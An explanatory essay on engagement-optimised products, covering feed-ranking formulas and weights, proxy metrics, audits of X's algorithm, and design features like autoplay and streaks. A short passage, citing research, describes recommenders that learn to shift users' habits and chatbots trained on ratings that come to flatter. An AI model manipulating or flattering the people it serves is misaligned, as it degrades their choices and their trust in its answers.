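# Whether AI and computing products are designed to make users serve machine objectives

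## Tools that serve people and systems that people serve

Critics of the technology industry claim that many computing products treat their users as a means to the goals of the system or its owner. They argue that social media feeds, chatbots and workplace software exist to increase measures such as minutes watched, messages sent, data collected or tasks completed. Designers and companies reply that people return to products because they find them useful.

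Someone with a leaking tap might open a video app to learn how to fix it and find a good clip in two minutes. The app then plays more videos, and he puts the phone down forty minutes later. He may have enjoyed the extra time and would choose it again. The software may also have learned from millions of other users which clips keep a person like him watching. Nobody could tell from watching him which mattered more.

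The dispute involves three separate questions: what the makers intended, what quantity they built the software to increase, and what happened to the people who used it. Much of the confusion comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to all three.

### An older complaint

The worry is older than the personal computer. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) described a change in the human operator's role. In the man-machine systems of the past, the operator supplied the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, and the mechanical parts only extended an arm or an eye. Licklider used a colleague's phrase for this, "mechanically extended man". In some large computer-centred control systems, however, engineers had tried to automate the whole job and fallen short, and people stayed on mainly to do what the engineers could not feasibly automate.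 He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines" and wrote that the people left in them were "there more to help than to be helped".

Licklider qualified his point by noting that people build every system to help somebody, though that somebody may be outside the system. The operator of a humanly extended machine is therefore still working for other people, by way of the machine. Ekbia and Nardi later used the word "heteromation" for a similar arrangement, in which computer systems rely on cheap or unpaid human work to reach their goals.

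Licklider himself wanted a partnership between people and computers, like that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. He had a personal reason to want this, because when he recorded his own working hours in 1957, he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on looking things up, calculating, plotting graphs and otherwise getting into a position to think. He hedged on the goals, though, writing that people would set them "at least in the early years".

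In *Capital Volume One*, Karl Marx contrasted the craftsman's tool with the nineteenth-century factory machine. A craftsman uses a tool and starts its movements himself. In the factory "the machine makes use of him", because the machine starts the motion and the worker has to keep up. The worker's skill also passes to the machine, so the owner can replace him at any time. Marx quoted a member of Parliament who told the House of Commons in 1863 that one person with two helpers used to mind two looms, and that one person now minded three without helpers. He thought workers could in principle be the masters of large-scale machinery, and he blamed capital's use of the machinery, rather than the machinery itself, for making them its appendages. Much the same distinction is still central to arguments about algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, time, monitor, rate or discipline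 work.

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist and design theorist, applied this complaint to everyday computing in *Being Analog*, a chapter of his book *The Invisible Computer*. He argued that designers work out what the technology needs and then ask people to conform. This machine-centred design goes with a habit of judging people by machine standards, which makes them look vague, distractible and illogical. Human-centred design starts from what people are good at, and by that standard they look creative and resourceful while the machine looks rigid. Norman also opposed the slogan of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair, "Science Finds, Industry Applies, Man Conforms", which Kirkus Reviews highlighted in its review of another of his books.

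Norman later complicated his own position in *Human-Centered Design Considered Harmful* (2005), a column that describes many successful tools that people had to adapt to. We eat at mealtimes set by the clock. Writing takes years to learn. Violinists contort their bodies around the instrument and often injure themselves, and the violin would fail a human-centred design review. Yet a violinist decides what to play, so adapting to a tool is weak evidence that a person serves its ends.

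A product can also be easy to use without serving its user's ends, and this matters more for current products. A video feed takes almost no effort to use, with no commands to memorise and no manual. By the standard of *Being Analog* that is a great success, but it doesn't settle whose ends the feed serves.

Even the word "user" tends to imply that a product serves the person using it. *Post-Userism*, a 2017 paper by Baumer and Brubaker on how designers think about the people they design for, quotes a software engineering standard that defines a user as someone who uses a product for a specific function and "benefits from a system during its utilization". Read strictly, this definition excludes anyone who gets nothing out of the product.

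### Three meanings of "machine objectives"

Sometimes "machine objectives" just means the company's goals, such as revenue, growth or lower labour costs. These goals are not especially mechanical, since a casino has the same sort.

In the technical sense, an objective is the quantity that engineers build or train a system to increase. The video app contains a recommender system, which is software that chooses and orders what each user sees. Its makers might like to maximise how glad people are to have watched, but they can't observe that directly, so they use a proxy metric, an easily measured substitute such as clicks. Many proxies are forms of engagement, which is measured use of a product, such as time spent, messages sent, clicks or days active. A related metric is retention, the share of users who come back after a set time, such as one day (D1) or thirty days (D30).

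A company can also raise a metric without writing it into any algorithm. In an A/B test, it gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. If the company always keeps the version with more watch time, then after five years of tests the product ends up shaped around watch time, even if each change was only to the colour of a button or the wording of a reminder.

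A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further, often with a reward model, a second model trained to score the chatbot's replies. They use the scores to select replies or to train the chatbot. This score, too, is a proxy for how good the reply is.

The most contested meaning of "machine objectives" is goals that a model acquires in training without anyone choosing them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) approaches these through incentives. A system has an incentive for some behaviour if that behaviour would increase its reward in training. Suppose a recommender is rewarded for the minutes a person spends watching clips. If engineers train it to maximise only the immediate reward, the best clip is whichever one the person will watch longest now. If they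 train it to maximise the total reward over time, the clip's effect on the person's tastes, mood and habits also matters, because changing these can make the person watch more later and so increase the reward.

This is why the time horizon matters. A recommender can't get someone addicted with a single clip, but one that optimises over many steps could in principle shift a person's habits a little at a time, without any engineer asking for it.

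An incentive does not guarantee a matching goal, however, because the system may have had too little data or training to find the rewarded behaviour. Carroll and colleagues reserve the word "intent" for systems that act on such incentives reliably, as if planning how their behaviour affects the objective. They say that this is not a claim about machine minds and that designers remain responsible. Researchers could test for intent by changing how a system's outputs affect people and seeing whether its behaviour shifts to keep its influence. Outsiders can rarely run this experiment on a live recommender, since they need the owner's permission and the results might embarrass the owner. The 2023 paper concludes that nobody can rule out systems learning to manipulate people without their designers intending it, which is a much weaker claim than saying that they do.

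The three meanings can refer to different things within a single product. Suppose a company wants subscriptions, so it trains its chatbot on users' ratings of the replies, and the resulting model tends to flatter. Subscriptions are the company's goal, and ratings are the metric. The flattery may be a goal of the model's own or only a habit that scored well.

### Three tests for "designed to"

Someone who says a product is "designed to" hold people's attention is making at least one of three claims, and each needs different evidence. A claim about stated intention depends on what the makers said they were trying to do, in public or among themselves. A claim about the optimised objective depends on what the software is built to increase, whatever anyone said. A claim about effects depends on what happened to users compared with what would have happened otherwise.

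A product's effects on its users are hard to establish because doing so requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition under which an action harms someone only if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. Comparing people before and after won't show this, because people change anyway and many of the changes are good. Reading the news, for example, is meant to change what people believe. An A/B test can supply the needed comparison, but only if the company measures something besides engagement.

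The video app shows how the tests can give different results. Suppose its founders sincerely wanted to teach practical skills and said so in every memo, but their engineers needed a number to train the recommender on and chose watch time. The app is then designed to keep people watching if judged by its optimised objective, but not if judged by its founders' stated intention. Its effects could be good or bad, since forty minutes of videos may leave one person able to replumb a bathroom and another short of sleep.

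Some people would reject the test of intention altogether. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in systems), coined the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does, which he used in his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise*. He thought it pointless to claim that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. Beer knew that the idea could be pushed too far, and he accepted that observers attribute purposes to systems. In one of his own examples, he concluded from the inconvenient train service near his home in Wales that the railway network existed to discourage him from travelling by rail.

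The blogger Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks the maxim is false. A hospital that cures two-thirds of its cancer patients is trying to cure as many as it can, not just two-thirds, but cancer is hard to cure. New York's buses emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide as a side effect of moving people around. He also objects that people who use the slogan pick whichever result of a system they like least and announce that it was the real aim.

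Alexander collected the replies in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* ("POSIWID" abbreviates the maxim). One reader argued that anyone who keeps a system going after learning its outcomes has tacitly accepted them as its real purpose. Alexander objects that this kind of argument blurs a distinction we need. He imagines a city department set up to emit carbon dioxide, where people sometimes ride motorcycles along the pipes. Everyone can tell this department from a bus service, and we use the word "purpose" to express the difference. But he grants that when a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, a hidden purpose is worth considering.

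In *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes...*, Aashish Reddy argues that the maxim misleads when bad outcomes come from the difficulty of the task, as with the hospital. It is a sound rule of thumb when they come from incentives inside the system, because a different structure would have produced different outcomes. Reddy also points out that an organisation contains many people with conflicting goals, so it may have no single intention.

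For software, Reddy's version seems about right. Long viewing sessions in an app trained on watch time follow from a target that engineers chose and could have chosen differently, so they are not a side effect like bus exhaust. Lost sleep is more like exhaust, at least until somebody at the company measures it. From then on, the company knows users are losing sleep and can do something about it. If it carries on regardless, that is good evidence of what it will tolerate, though not proof that anyone wanted users to be tired.

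### Serving, persuading and manipulating

A product serves users when it helps with what they came to do, or with something they would be glad of on reflection. Products also try to change what people want, and some ways of doing that are fine.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion by whether the influence is hidden. Persuasion offers someone reasons they can evaluate, and coercion removes options until only one rational choice is left. People usually know when either is happening. Manipulation, on this account, is intentionally and covertly steering someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Methods include lying, playing on guilt or temptation, and exploiting mental shortcuts such as following the crowd. A nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it makes people stop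 and think. Putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, though the benefit may justify it. Dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people into choices against their own interests, are often manipulative in this sense.

Recent work on AI makes a similar distinction. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) says that rational persuasion succeeds only when the evidence stands up to the person's own scrutiny, while manipulation deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

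Two parts of these definitions, intention and covertness, are hard to apply to software. If a recommender trained on watch time learns a trick that no engineer thought of, it is unclear who intended it. Carroll and colleagues cite a weaker standard held by some philosophers, under which a manipulator need only pursue an aim while being reckless about the means. That would fit a company that trains on minutes watched and never checks how its recommender gets people to watch. Covertness is difficult because hardly anyone understands how a feed chooses what to show. If hidden influence were enough to count as manipulation, nearly every feed would be manipulating nearly everyone, and the word would stop being useful.

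The definition therefore has to depend mainly on the exploited weakness. A product manipulates a user when it exploits a weakness in how they make decisions to influence them in a way they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The test of intention separately covers whether anyone meant the product to do this.

When the video app shows the two-minute repair, it serves the man with the leaking tap. If it then displays the price of a repair kit next to the price of a plumber, the comparison is meant to persuade him. Carroll and colleagues describe how a recommender could nudge people into a long series because those who have watched several episodes feel they must finish. If the app keeps the man watching that way without his noticing, it manipulates him.

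People can also serve a system's objective without being manipulated. A warehouse worker whose scanner shows the next shelf and the seconds allowed to reach it may know exactly what the software is for. He follows its instructions because that is his job.

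## How feeds turn attention into a number and maximise it

A feed is a sorted list. When someone opens X or Facebook, the app could show thousands of posts, but only one can go at the top of the screen. The recommender system gives each post a score and puts the highest-scoring posts first. The score depends on the objective the company chooses.

### From a pile of posts to an order

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of that code, follows a single request from start to finish. The software first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and a model picks others from strangers, using past behaviour to judge which posts are promising for this user.

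A ranking model then predicts what the user would do with each post. It makes about sixty predictions per post, such as how likely she is to like it, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight, a number that the company has set for that action, and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + … + wₙ × P(action n)

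Here P(action 1) is the predicted probability that this user takes the first action on this post, and w₁ is the weight on that action. Actions the company wants more of have positive weights, and actions such as reporting have negative ones. A few terms use an expected amount, such as seconds spent looking at the post, in place of the probability. The software then sorts the posts by score.

Suppose Maria's feed has two candidate posts, a friend's photos from a walk and a stranger's angry post about parking charges. The figures are invented.

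| Post | Chance that Maria likes it | Chance that Maria replies |
|---|---|---|
| Walk photos | 20% | 1% |
| Parking charges | 5% | 4% |

With a weight of 1 on likes and 3 on replies, the photos score 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23 and the parking post scores 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17, so Maria sees the photos first. If the company raises the reply weight to 10, the photos score 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 and the parking post scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 5, and the parking post ranks first at any higher weight. A negative weight on the "not interested" button can reverse the order again. If there is a 2 per cent chance that Maria presses it on the parking post and no chance that she presses it on the photos, a weight of −10 lowers the parking post's score by 0.20 to 0.25, and the photos rank first.

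Maria's habits and the model's predictions stayed the same throughout. Engineers train the model to predict accurately what Maria will do, and those predictions could serve almost any purpose. The objective is in the weights, which somebody has to choose.

X's software also adjusts the scores after adding them up. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and a third keeps about 44 per cent, so that one account can't fill the screen. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75 per cent. The fifty highest-scoring posts then go through a final check for rule-breaking content, and about 35 reach the user.

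### What YouTube, Facebook and X chose to count

YouTube's recommendations used to favour videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 the company switched to its best-known objective, watch time. In 2016 three Google engineers, Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, described a later version that ranked videos by expected watch time per showing, which is roughly the chance of a click multiplied by the minutes a person watches after clicking. If 10 per cent of people click on a video with a lurid thumbnail and give up after half a minute, it averages 0.05 minutes per showing. A plain repair video that 4 per cent click on and watch for six minutes averages 0.24 minutes, so it ranks higher even though fewer people click on it.

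YouTube's switch to watch time for recommending videos was probably an improvement for viewers, but it also made increasing the minutes they watched the goal. YouTube no longer relies on watch time alone. It said in 2021 that its recommendations also drew on likes, dislikes, shares and viewers' survey answers.

In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its News Feed ranking around what it called "meaningful social interactions", with the stated aim of getting people to interact more with friends and family. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, a like earned a post one point, while in January 2018 a reshare earned five and a text comment 15 to 30. Emoji reactions, including the angry face, counted five times as much as a like, Nieman Lab (2021) reported.

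The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, had complained in an email about which posts now did well on Facebook. A post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's posts on animals and self-care struggled to reach readers. Peretti had a business interest, since BuzzFeed depended on Facebook traffic, but his complaint is what one would expect from the formula, because arguments between strangers produce a lot of comments.

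Facebook's staff set the weights in a hurry, according to an internal note quoted by CNN. The note said that the team built the first version in just over a month, and its writer asked how anyone could use rigorous research to decide the value of a like against a comment in that time. A spokeswoman replied that much research had gone into the change, that the company had tested several versions, and that earlier rankings had also counted likes, comments and shares. Facebook also said in its defence that partisan divisions have a long history, Fox Business reported in *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. None of this is evidence that Facebook wanted people to quarrel. Its stated intention was friendly conversation, but it optimised for comments, which turned out to be a poor proxy for that.

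These weights are also out of date. By September 2020, an emoji reaction earned between zero and two points. Facebook constantly adjusts its formula and, unlike X, does not publish its current weights.

X has changed its numbers several times. When the company, then called Twitter, first released code in 2023, a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply the tweet's author answered for 75, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. In January 2026, X published the code of a new system, and X's owner, Elon Musk, promised updates every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X (2026) describes the ranking model as a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from its sister company's language model, Grok. The August 2026 release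 added the weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick listed the values in force in early December 2026. He is an outsider who reads each release with the help of an AI model.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying to an original post by a mutual follower | 20 |
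| Sending the post to a friend privately | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Liking the post | 0.708 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.274 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights in such a table multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, and the formula never counts the reports a post has already received, so one report doesn't cancel 330 likes, as people often assume. A one-in-a-thousand chance that Maria reports a post lowers its score in her feed by 0.234, about as much as a one-in-three chance of a like would raise it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* adds that, according to the code, the weights account for how common each action is. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score, so a large weight doesn't show how much the company cares about an action.

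Time spent counts for little in X's formula. In the version that the blogger read, each expected second of looking at a post added 0.004, so two minutes of reading added about as much as a like predicted with certainty. The large positive weights are on sharing and conversation, which may well keep people on the app, since every reply gives somebody else a reason to come back.

The formula also includes some signs of displeasure. In August the weight on "not interested" was −43.2 and a like was worth 0.5, according to Social Media Today. The penalty has since grown, but the weight on a like has grown faster, so "not interested" now counts about 79 times as much as a like, down from about 86. X has also begun to label posts that try to attract replies. X writes in its description of the label, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." Mick thinks this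 rule is in effect but could not confirm it, because one switch is missing from the public code. Nobody outside the company can check that the site runs exactly the code X has published.

Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said the company wants a system that people like, trust and find fair, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub*. Outsiders can now compare that stated intention with the weights.

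### Why a longer visit can be a worse one

A company that wants to make its users happy can still go wrong if it assumes that people stay longer when they are enjoying themselves. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this failure mathematically. It starts with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps without thinking. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away.

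In the model, a person has an impulsive self and a considered self. She watches items one at a time. To watch each one, she gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. While her considered self is still interested, each item is worth v to her on average. After each item, her considered self wants to continue with probability q. If q is 0.8, she has a one-in-five chance of having had enough after each item, so she wants five items on average. In general, she wants an average of 1/(1 − q) items.

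The impulsive self can overrule this. After any item there is a probability p that impulse carries her straight on to the next one before she has considered leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Once she has had enough, she keeps watching until the impulse fails, which takes p/(1 − p) further items on average. She gets nothing from them and loses W on each. Adding the wanted and unwanted items together gives:

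average length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The term with p in it lengthens the visit and reduces the benefit. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the figures are:

| Moreishness (p) | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 10 | 0 |

If p rises any further, her considered self foresees that a visit will do her more harm than good, and she stops coming. Her visits are therefore longest when they leave her with no net benefit. A company that watched only the middle column would see steady progress until its users suddenly quit.

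The company could also have lengthened visits by making the content better. With p at zero and q at 0.9, she again watches ten items on average, and her net benefit is ten. Session lengths would look the same in both cases, so the company can't tell from them whether it is helping.

Kleinberg and colleagues also work through a case in which more moreish posts are more valuable, as a gripping documentary might be. The user's benefit can then rise with engagement up to a point and fall after it, but maximum engagement still leaves the user with no benefit. Interface features such as autoplay can have a similar effect to moreish content, depending on what they play.

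The model shows what can happen, but it leaves out habits that build up over months and assumes that people can estimate how a typical visit will go. I would guess that the man with the leaking tap is too optimistic about this, and people like him could keep coming back to something that makes them slightly worse off.

### What an audit of Twitter found

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023; journal version 2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether a real feed gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked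 participants about every tweet, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

The comparison with recent tweets matters because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets however the feed is ranked.

Milli and colleagues measured the differences using standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the ratings vary. Social scientists usually call 0.2 SD a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one. Tweets that the algorithm chose were angrier (0.47 SD), more partisan (0.24 SD) and more hostile to the other political side (0.24 SD). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. The algorithm's choices also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD.

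The researchers expected the algorithm's tweets to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that companies test rankings for retention and that people return to things that make them feel good. Readers reported slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

The results were mixed on whether the algorithm showed people what they wanted. Participants rated its tweets very slightly higher overall than recent tweets from accounts they followed, by 0.06 SD, but rated its political tweets lower than recent political tweets from those accounts, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

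The study covers one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also had to consider every tweet, whereas most people scroll past many. X has since replaced the ranking system, but a newer study had similar findings. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared two of their feeds, one of accounts they followed and one that the algorithm selected. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. This is weaker evidence of dissatisfaction than Milli's survey, because people sometimes want to read things they disagree with.

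### Experiments on live feeds

Researchers need an experiment to learn how a ranking affects people, because an audit only compares what two rankings would show. Platforms rarely let outsiders run such experiments, so some researchers use a browser extension to rearrange the feed on the participant's own computer. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes this method.

In a study published in *Science* in November 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 participants for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic acts, and the extension moved them up or down the feed. Participants who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt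 colder by about the same amount.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a much larger test, with 9,386 adults recruited through survey companies between July and October 2024. A control group kept the platform's usual ranking, and the others got one of five alternatives, four of which aimed to reduce polarisation while the fifth added news. Three of the ten outcomes the researchers had named in advance showed statistically significant effects: polarisation, positive experiences on the platform and active time. The paper's subtitle describes the result as reducing polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement".

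In another experiment, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to one of the two feeds it offers, algorithmic or chronological, for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more, and some of their political opinions became more conservative. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following accounts that the algorithm had led them to follow. This also matters for the Twitter audit, because a feed of followed accounts already reflects some of the algorithm's past influence.

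*Notable links* (2026) points out that studies of other platforms' algorithms have had different results. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on polarisation over periods of up to three months. None of these experiments can show what would happen if a platform changed the ranking for everybody, because writers and publishers would then adapt to the new formula, as BuzzFeed had to in 2018.

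### Does behaviour show what people want?

Defenders of engagement-based ranking usually appeal to "revealed preference", the economists' term for the idea that people's choices show what they want. This defence is reasonable. People open X voluntarily, and surveys can mislead, because someone may tell a researcher that he wants long articles about trade policy and then never open one. If people disliked the algorithm's choices, the participants in the Twitter audit should also have rated them lower overall, but they did not.

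The audit's result on political tweets is harder to reconcile with the defence. The ranking that increased time on the site also picked political tweets that people said they wanted less. The formula counts furious and friendly replies alike as engagement, so it can treat annoyance as interest.

In Kleinberg's model, the considered self decides whether to visit a feed, so return visits are better evidence of a person's real interests than session length. This partly supports the possible defence that retention is a better guide than clicks or minutes because people would stop returning to a feed that was bad for them. Agarwal and colleagues, whose work Milli and colleagues describe, have built a recommender on this principle that learns from when people return. But people in Kleinberg's model keep returning as long as a visit does them any good, so they may return to a feed that is better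 than nothing even when a much better one is possible.

On this evidence, the defence holds up fairly well for feeds as a whole but poorly for political posts. People's behaviour is some guide to what they want, but it is least reliable for the posts that provoke them.

### Ranking by surveys and by agreement

A company can instead ask people. Few users answer surveys, so it has to train a model on the answers it gets and predict how everyone else would have replied. YouTube does this with ratings of one to five stars, and it said in 2021 that it counts time spent on a video as "valued" only if the viewer gives the video four or five. The company can then give the predicted answer its own weight in the ranking formula, as with any other action.

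Milli and colleagues simulated such a ranking by keeping the ten tweets that each participant most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty the person had judged. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. People apparently object to insults mainly when they are the target. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not lean further towards the reader's own side.

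"Bridging" rankings address this problem by favouring posts that people on different sides approve of. Suppose 90 per cent of left-wing readers and 20 per cent of right-wing readers approve of one post, and half of each group approves of another. If the groups are the same size, the first post has the higher average approval, 55 per cent against 50. But a ranking based on each post's approval in the group that likes it less puts the second post first, with 50 per cent against 20. X uses a related rule for Community Notes, the reader-written corrections under posts, which appear only if people who usually disagree with each other find them helpful.

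How much these rankings reduce engagement depends on what they replace. Twitter's own tests and the *Nature* experiment both found that people use the site less when algorithmic ranking is replaced altogether with a chronological feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* suggests that a more selective change can reduce engagement only slightly or not at all, at least over the length of a study. Milli and colleagues could not measure how their survey-based feed affected engagement, because nobody scrolled through it.

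Some researchers would rather let users set the weights. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, present MySky, a Bluesky feed whose workings users can see and change. Such tools help only if they use information about users besides their behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even an altruistic browser plug-in would end up promoting whatever got the most engagement if it could learn only from a person's activity.

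## Interface features that prolong use

The interface affects how much effort it takes to reach the next video, which ranking selects, and how much it takes to stop. A company can change the interface without changing the ranking formula, and some of the changes are tiny, such as playing the next clip automatically.

### How the features work

Researchers use the term "stopping cues" for points that give people an occasion to do something else, such as the last page of a newspaper or the week that television viewers once had to wait for the next episode. Infinite scroll removes these cues by loading new posts before the reader reaches the bottom. Aza Raskin designed it in 2006 to spare people from clicking through to another page, and he has since said he regrets it. Autoplay removes the break between videos. On Netflix, the next episode starts after five seconds unless the viewer intervenes.

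Notifications reach people after they have closed an app. Some contain news, such as a message from a friend. Others contain only a prompt to look, which a company can send at any time.

Variable rewards keep people checking their feeds. The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that pigeons pecked a key most persistently when food arrived after an unpredictable number of pecks. Feeds are similarly unpredictable, since users only occasionally find something delightful. This unpredictability doesn't have to be designed, because friends post irregularly.

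A streak is a count of consecutive days of use. Snapchat counts days on which two friends have both sent each other pictures, and both lose the streak if either misses a day. Duolingo counts days of language practice. A Duolingo user who misses day 4 loses almost nothing, but missing day 301 erases a count built up over most of a year, even though that day's lesson is worth no more than any other.

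Making cancellation difficult affects people who have already decided to leave. If a customer can join in two clicks but must phone during office hours to cancel, she may reasonably pay for another month to avoid the call. This raises retention even if she doesn't use the product.

Notifications can make opening an app a habit. Suppose Maria posts a photo and her phone buzzes when somebody comments on it. She taps the notification, enjoys the comment and scrolls for a while. This happens many times, often at the bus stop. After some weeks she takes out her phone there even when it hasn't buzzed, because waiting for a bus has become the cue. *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), from the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, describes habitual consumption as a repeated, unconscious pattern that such cues set off. Maria may have chosen to open the app at first, but now she sometimes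 opens it without deciding to. Turning off notifications would help her less now than it would have at the start.

### What designers taught, and who objected

In 2009, B. J. Fogg, who founded the Persuasive Technology Lab at Stanford University, published the best-known model of how to get people to do things. In this model, a person does something only if she has enough motivation, is able to do it and receives a prompt, all at the same moment. Fogg first called the prompt a "trigger" and renamed it ten years later because the word had picked up bad connotations, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *The Fogg Behavior Model*. A person's ability to do a task is limited by the part she finds hardest, so many people will give up on a confusing tax form even if it is free and quick to send.

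The model implies that designers can often increase use more easily by reducing the effort involved than by making people want the product more. Autoplay removes nearly all of that effort, because the viewer doesn't have to do anything to keep watching.

In his 2003 book *Persuasive Technology*, Fogg defined persuasion as trying to change attitudes or behaviour without coercion or deception, which rules out hidden charges and trick questions. He also warned that computers can be more persistent than any human persuader and cannot take responsibility for what they do. Two of his Stanford students proposed a golden rule that designers should never try to persuade people of anything the designers themselves would not consent to be persuaded of. These ethical limits give little guidance on infinite scroll, which neither deceives nor coerces anyone.

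Nir Eyal, a writer and former games and advertising entrepreneur, turned ideas like Fogg's into a method in *Hooked* (2014). His "hook" is a loop of four steps: a trigger, an action, a variable reward and an investment. Maria's buzzing phone is the trigger, her tap is the action and the comment is the reward. Her reply is the investment, because it may bring an answer and another buzz. Eyal aims for feelings such as boredom or loneliness to become the trigger, so that the user opens the app without any message from the company.

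Eyal defends the method by arguing that it can also get people to exercise, save money or learn Spanish. He tells designers to ask whether they would use the product themselves and whether it materially improves people's lives, and he thinks companies should help users who develop a harmful dependency. In later work he argued that most people can learn to manage distraction, and that telling them technology has hijacked their brains makes them feel helpless. His two questions are sensible, but a designer can answer both without finding out how the product affects people.

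Tristan Harris, who studied in Fogg's lab and later worked as a design ethicist at Google, compared the phone to a slot machine in a widely read 2016 essay. He objected to putting the burden on users' self-control when large teams of skilled people work full time to wear it down. Harris knew the industry from inside, but he based his argument on experience and analogy, with little measurement.

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll's research on real slot machines complicates the comparison. For *Addiction by Design* (2012), she spent years interviewing gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas. Heavy players told her they weren't really playing to win. They wanted to stay in "the machine zone", their name for a trance in which they forgot worries, time and other people. A big win could even annoy them because it interrupted play. The industry tracked "time on device" and designed chairs,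 screens and payout patterns to extend it. If Schüll is right, the suspense of an uncertain reward matters less than a smooth, uninterrupted rhythm, so autoplay and infinite scroll resemble slot machines more closely than features built on unpredictable rewards do. The harm is usually smaller, however, because most people who scroll too long lose an evening rather than their savings, as the gamblers did.

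### How common dark patterns are

Harry Brignull, a British user-experience designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps that make people do things they didn't mean to, such as buying or signing up for something. He set up a website to name and shame examples, and now prefers the term "deceptive patterns". One of his early types was the "roach motel", which is easy to get into and hard to get out of. Academics have since widened the idea to include designs that capture attention, such as autoplay. That stretches Brignull's definition, since a viewer who lets the next episode play may know what is happening.

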